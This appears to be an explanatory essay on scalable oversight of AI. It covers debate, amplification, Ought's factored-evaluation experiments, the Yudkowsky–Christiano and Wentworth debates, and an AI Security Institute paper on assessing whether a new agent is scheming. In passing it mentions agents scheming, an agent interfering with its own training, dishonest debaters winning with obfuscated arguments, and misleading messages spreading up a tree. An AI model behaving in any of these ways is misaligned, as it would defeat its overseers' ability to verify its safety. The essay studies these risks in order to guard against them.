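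The judge in this experiment was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge. The computations must also have been extremely robust, because 76 random checks could give such a low chance of error only if at least about 30% of the judgements had to be wrong to change the result. Guan and colleagues say that no earlier protocol designed to work with any source of judgements had an implementation they could compare with theirs.

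### When the pieces are still matters of judgement

All these methods need someone or something that can give trustworthy answers to small questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, argues that people often can't give such answers about AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who helped design debate and both of the later versions described above, is a co-author.

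The paper considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. People and agents combine the research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, but argues that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

One reason a flaw can go unnoticed at every step is that some pieces of the task still have no clear answer, such as deciding how much evidence an experiment on a small model provides about a much more capable agent. Most experts may be wrong about this in the same direction, and their mistake could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

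Scientists have often made such mistakes and corrected them later. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But if people wrongly conclude that a new AI is safe, they may release it and suffer serious harm before they discover the error. If AI systems that do research are trained on human approval, this may get worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

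The paper's condition for division to help is that each piece be easier to judge than the whole. This is probably too weak when every piece has to be right. Suppose people judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time and each of five pieces correctly 85% of the time (invented figures). If their errors are independent, they get all five pieces right only 44% of the time. To do better than judging the whole question, they would have to get each piece right more than 90% of the time. The condition is more reasonable if the final answer can be right despite some mistakes on the pieces.

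### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if people judge every piece correctly. In the paper's example, ten research papers each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Together they seem very reassuring, but all ten may assume that the "persona selection model", one theory of why AI agents behave as they do, is the right way to understand the agent. If it isn't, all ten may be misleading.

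The numbers in this example are invented, because the paper gives none. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, each paper's result is twice as likely to come from a harmless agent as from a scheming one. If the theory is wrong, a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a harmless one.

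A reviewer who reads one paper and allows for the chance that the theory is wrong should lower her estimate of the probability of scheming to 35%. The table shows the result of combining several such reviews.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are treated as independent | Probability allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
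| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

With ten papers, the person who treats them as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 30, even though no reviewer has made a mistake. More papers based on the same theory can't bring the true risk below about 9%, so a single study of whether the theory is right could be more useful than all of them.

In this example, somebody could find the problem by asking what the papers have in common, but often it will be harder to find. The agents may share training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the papers may use the same methods. Three or more papers may depend on one another even if no two of them do, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. The connections can also change. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible may become unreliable at once.

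Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then depend on whoever chose them. The AI Security Institute's researchers suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where shared assumptions can be recorded in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. They don't think current oversight protocols handle the problem satisfactorily. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so it could take a shared assumption into account within one division of the task. But ten papers have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false conclusions, and each additional paper doubles that number.

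### How researchers could test this

The paper proposes several experiments but reports none. Researchers need questions that are hard for the people being tested but have known answers. They could use questions that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, or research projects that finished after the AI's training data ended.

With such questions, the researchers could measure whether a new protocol helps non-experts combine evidence that is connected in complicated ways, and compare it with existing protocols. They could also ask AI agents to predict groups of related events, to test whether the agents account for how the events are related. Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers. The researchers would score these by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer papers to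 check and combine.

In the test closest to the problem of hidden flaws, one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of errors people miss. Finding these errors may still be easier than finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the AI that plants an error knows where it is, while Barnes and Christiano's debaters built arguments whose flaws they couldn't find themselves.

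## Which judgements stay with the person

In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. In 2022, Ought used the question of whether a trial was double-blind to show how small the pieces of a divided task can get. The question splits into one about the participants and one about the researchers. The participant question splits again into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew which group they were in. To answer the placebo question, someone first finds the paragraphs that might mention a placebo. In the smallest piece of the task, a worker reads a single paragraph and says whether it states that there was a placebo, how sure she is, and which words show it. Ought gave such pieces to language models, but a person with two minutes could do one too.

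### What the worker keeps and what she loses

The table lists judgements that she can still make on such a page, with invented examples.

| Judgement | Example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a plain question | She knows what it means for a paragraph to state something | A familiar word has a special meaning in the field |
| Applying common sense and values | Capsules that look identical but contain only sugar count as a placebo | The consequences aren't visible from the page |
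| Choosing the next subquestion | She asks whether the capsules also tasted the same | The right method is one she has never met |
| Noticing that a question is badly put | The trial compared surgery with exercise, so asking about a placebo makes little sense | The question reads well but is the wrong one to ask |
| Declining to answer | The paragraph ends before describing the second group | The person above treats "can't tell" as "no" |

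The first two are the main reason to have a person there, but a system meant to exceed human ability may not be able to rely on them. Ought gave the example of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A native speaker can tell immediately, but a system that relies on her judgement will never handle a language that none of its workers know. Ought therefore considered working out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases within it, making hardly any use of the workers' knowledge of the language. It admitted that finding the right way to divide the task would be much harder than judging the sentences.

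Time limits and narrow pages remove other abilities altogether. Someone who studies a subject for months gets better at dividing its problems and changes the concepts she thinks with. Like the student with the textbook problem, she gains tacit skill that a worker who starts fresh on every page has no time to build.

She also has no sense of the whole task. An engineer who had worked on laser equipment said that the best fix for a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and that a problem with a chip sometimes went away once somebody realised the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. He could make such connections only because he knew a great deal about the project. In his view, ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to explain things to one another constantly, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

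Finally, the worker may not know what her work is for. Her answer about the placebo might help a doctor choose a treatment or help a company write a misleading advertisement. She still has her values, but she can't apply them if the page doesn't show how her answer will be used.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, based an argument on this last point in 2018. Christiano replied to it almost paragraph by paragraph.

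Yudkowsky started from the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for turning Chinese messages into Chinese replies. On Yudkowsky's reading, the whole system may understand Chinese although the man doesn't. The man then has no influence over what the system says, so if a reply is a dinner order, it won't reflect his tastes. In the same way, good people who each carry out one small part of a huge computation don't make the computation good, because their goodness affects only what they understand.

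Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and his approach didn't assume that they do. He claimed that systems go wrong when something in them searches hard for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add enough ability that way. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and are gone when the day ends. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor good enough to build from. He thought they could do it only by operating a program that understood the subject when they didn't. They couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

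Ought's argument that a tree can run any algorithm shows that the outcome Yudkowsky feared is always possible, since workers can carry out a program without knowing what it does. The argument doesn't help Christiano, who needs workers at every level to understand enough to notice a bad aim. He accepted that well-meaning workers could end up running a harmful search, which would put his method "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by experiment, on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

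They also disagreed about how far the process could go. Christiano had compared it to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by learning to imitate the results of its own search. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, so every game has an outside check. Amplification relies only on the opinions of the people in it. If their answers stop improving with more thought, repeating the process won't improve them further.

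Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. He was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the plan, each person's time had to stay short, because training needs a great many examples and people who spend a month on each can't supply enough.

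Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could point to a result that would have changed the other's mind. Christiano's position depends on whether written notes can substitute for a long memory. The relay players' experience with notes is not encouraging, but they had only ten minutes, and the disagreement was about what a person could do in a day.

Yudkowsky also objects that a person can't tell from results alone whether a system does only what was asked. Suppose an AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't add such extras. Christiano didn't expect exact imitation, so he hoped that a stronger system would supervise the weaker one and look inside it for signs of unwanted aims.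 An amplified group would then make this judgement instead of the individual worker.

### Wentworth's comparison with companies

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, argued more bluntly in 2022 that people are bad at dividing intellectual work. He thought anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people already knew this. He called his argument a rant and warned that it gave his intuitions rather than his considered view.

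In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants from it. Wentworth expects that a business owner who was also a legal expert would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He thinks people still haven't solved this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of money to do it.

Wentworth also passed on a participant's account of Ought's relay. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own report. The account matches most of the report, but the three players who solved Prize Strings built on one another's work, and only four problems were solved, so a lone solver can't have appeared often.

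Other readers objected that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can put in a hundred times the hours. Oversight, though, depends on whether they can still succeed when no one person does a large share of the thinking. He was also unconvinced by the example of assembly lines, which shows only that some work divides well. A method for making AI safe has to divide every subproblem it runs into, so it fails if people can't divide even one of them.

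Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the best general answer. He listed ways in which a tree of identical AI workers would differ from a company:

- The workers would all be trying to do the task, without careers or departments to protect.
- They could all use a sophisticated way of working together that someone had designed once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee.
- The tree could be vastly larger than any organisation.
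- Outsiders wouldn't impose rules on it as they do on large institutions.

On the first point, Wentworth thought that most bureaucrats already mean well. He accepted the second, but said that if so much depends on it, proposals should give it a central place and researchers should test it on people now. He was not persuaded by the third, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai noted that economists explain most of the waste in organisations by people's differing interests, and asked why the waste would remain without those differences. Wentworth answered that people who want the same thing still have to find out what matters most. A member of a shared house gave an example. Early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million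 chance of infection he or she took on, and the negotiations mostly stopped. The housemates had trusted one another all along, but had lacked an easy way to compare how much one person valued a dinner with the risk it posed to another.

Dai wasn't convinced, since a tree with unlimited free labour can support a lot of negotiation. That is a fair reply about the labour required, but it doesn't address Wentworth's other worry. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping, the worker above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, workers choose among many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those they find hardest to leave out. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, and it gets worse as the tree grows. No one has measured how often it would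 happen with real workers.

Wentworth said that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone. He pictured them working in the same room and posting long messages on forums. He and his critics therefore agree that a group can do better than one person. They disagree about whether this still holds when the contributions are short and the contributors can't talk freely.

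### Saunders's manual

Saunders thought people misjudged such trees because they wrongly pictured each worker as someone hired on Mechanical Turk who sees a question, thinks briefly and does whatever seems sensible. If the workers did only that, the only reason to trust the tree would be that they are decent people who reason in a human way. Saunders found that reason too weak, because such a tree might hand control to some unsafe process without anyone intending it.

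He preferred an arrangement in which a team of safety researchers writes a manual on how to divide questions. The team tests the manual on many workers, learns how they tend to use it, and monitors their work. He compared this with translation. A trained translator can produce the German for any ten-word English sentence she receives, though nobody could write down the German for all of them. Similarly, a worker who has studied the manual takes the place of a table of responses too large to write.

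This is more than ordinary crowd work because everyone follows shared strategies, which can improve as the team learns. It is also close to the one point that Wentworth granted Shah. Some people had originally liked the approach because a system that learned to reason from people might cope with problems that no researcher had foreseen. One reader objected that a manual gives up this part of the appeal, because researchers again have to foresee the problems.

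Saunders partly agreed. A worker with a manual can still handle a question with a typo, where a fixed table would fail, and the researchers can add a thousand extra questions as sanity checks. But a worker who sees only a sentence or two won't notice much beyond typos.

The people who write the manual have time to learn, memory of earlier failures, a view of the whole task and knowledge of its purpose, all of which the worker lacks because of the limits. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it also means much of the tree's good judgement comes from people who aren't bounded workers.

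### What a small trial can show

Shah thinks that a few dozen people failing to solve a hard problem in short turns is only weak evidence against the whole idea. Suppose each agent can ask two subquestions, and each round of amplification and distillation adds one level to the tree. After 99 rounds, the trained model imitates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or roughly 10³⁰. Shah would consider even a hundred times as many rounds reasonable if imperfect training required them. He expects a tree of that size to rely on something like brute force, with little resemblance to how one person thinks, so we can learn almost nothing about it from forty people working in a shared document.

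Shah had predicted trouble before anyone played the relay. For one hard problem, he expected the relay to take over 50 times as long as one person would, or more than 250 hours, which would require 1,500 players with ten minutes each. He thought a 45-minute problem looked much more doable. Wentworth had also expected the experiment to fail, so a failure does little to decide between their views.

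Success in a small trial on a very hard task can be much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trial would succeed 10% of the time if the idea works at full scale and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Someone who gives the idea a 50% chance of working should lower that to about 48% after a failure, but raise it to about 83% after a success. Ought seems to have chosen its tasks with this in mind. According to Shah, it chose tasks whose success would have supported a case for safety, rather than tasks whose failure would have ruled the idea out.

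Shah's own argument implies one way to test this defence. He accepts that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group of 15-minute workers does at least slightly better than a smaller one. Researchers could check this by giving the same questions to trees of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. If the results stopped improving, or got worse, that would count against larger trees too.

Researchers could also separate finding a good division from carrying it out, a distinction made in a series of essays that Shah reviewed. Debate works only if a suitable tree of claims exists, with end points that the judge can verify confidently. A tree of bounded workers also has to find that tree of claims. The essays expressed cautious optimism about debate and doubt about the workers, because people normally learn to divide a subject well only after long study. An experiment could give half of the groups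 a division prepared by an expert and have the other half make their own. The difference in their results would show how much depends on choosing the subquestions.

Researchers need an expert to tell whether the answers are right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, Bowman and colleagues describe bringing experts in only at the end, to catch mistakes that would otherwise show up only as harm in the real world. The hope is to gain enough confidence in a method to use it later where no expert can check. That use would still be an extrapolation, because someone could already answer the test questions.

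Small trials are better at exposing particular flaws. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends testing oversight methods on people where language models can't yet carry them out. It recommends starting with small studies to improve the experimental design, and cites the debates in which dishonest players won with ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. A few people were enough to find those flaws, and nothing suggests that a larger argument would be free of them.

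Trees of language models are much cheaper to run at scale, but their results are harder to interpret because a current model has probably read the algebra textbook. If a tree of such models solves the problem from the middle of the book, the understanding may have come from combining the short pieces of work, or each worker may have had it from the start. A fair test would compare the tree with one copy of the same model, given the same total computation, on material that neither had seen.

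### Why keep the steps if training discards them

The dispute about division assumes that the steps are worth having. A reader of Ought's talk thought the argument was circular. Researchers want a model to learn good reasoning, which is hard to teach from questions and final answers alone, so they have people write out small steps. Some of the resulting trees of steps are far too large to run, so the researchers instead train a model on the questions and final answers, which is what they had set out to avoid.

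Researchers could train a model to imitate single steps. People could then still read the whole tree of steps, but it would be no smaller. If a problem takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps and a model handles 90% of them, people still have to do 110 billion. At a minute each, that is roughly 900,000 years of full-time work. Ought concluded that a practical system must replace whole branches with a model's answers, which hides the steps inside those branches.

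The best reply is that some steps remain visible in each round of amplification. People can still read the newest layer of subquestions and judge whether they made sense and whether the conclusion followed. In the first round, experts discussing a question might do just as well as the tree. By the tenth, the questions would be too hard for them, while the tree could use assistants as capable as the entire previous tree.

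This answers the charge of circularity better than it answers the worry about safety. Ought hoped that a bad result would have to come from a series of steps that people had approved. That no longer holds once a trained model replaces a branch, so Ought expected training to need tools for looking inside the model as well as examples for it to copy.

### From human workers to language models

The answer to Wei Dai's question about the experiments is that Ought ended its work on factored evaluation in late 2019 and began building Elicit. Elicit at first helped people make forecasts and later helped researchers review scientific papers.

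Ought explained in 2022 that its failed experiments had been hard to learn from, because the team couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or a simpler task would have shown it working. Before testing anything, the team also had to choose between essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts, which felt about as hard as choosing the method. With a product, users' needs determined the tasks. Ought acknowledged that what is useful to customers isn't always informative about safety. It also said that the models of the time were "barely capable enough" to stand in for crowd workers.

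Ought still divided the work into small pieces after the change, building its system from parts that it didn't train together towards a single final score. It hoped that small models with narrow tasks would have less opportunity to hide what they were doing, and that people could check each part separately. By then more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and users reported saving one or two hours a week. Those numbers show that people found it useful, but they don't measure whether dividing the work made its answers more trustworthy.

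People no longer had to read the paragraph about the placebo. They gave a thumbs up or down when they noticed a good or bad answer, and Ought paid contractors to evaluate other answers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought's later statement of its approach, also has people demonstrate the short tasks and give feedback on them. The designer can divide the work in advance, but for larger systems Ought preferred dividing it as the work goes on. A model can then choose even the next subquestion.

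Models have improved greatly since 2022, and few of the pieces in the placebo tree are likely to need a person now. Users can still report wrong answers they notice, but those who use the system because they can't read the studies themselves won't notice many.

Other decisions are harder to hand over. In one procedure Ought sketched, a researcher discards every study whose risk of bias is higher than she would accept. If none are left, she relaxes her question and starts again. A model can estimate the risk of bias, but how much risk to accept and how far to relax the question depend on what she wants the answer for, which isn't in the studies.
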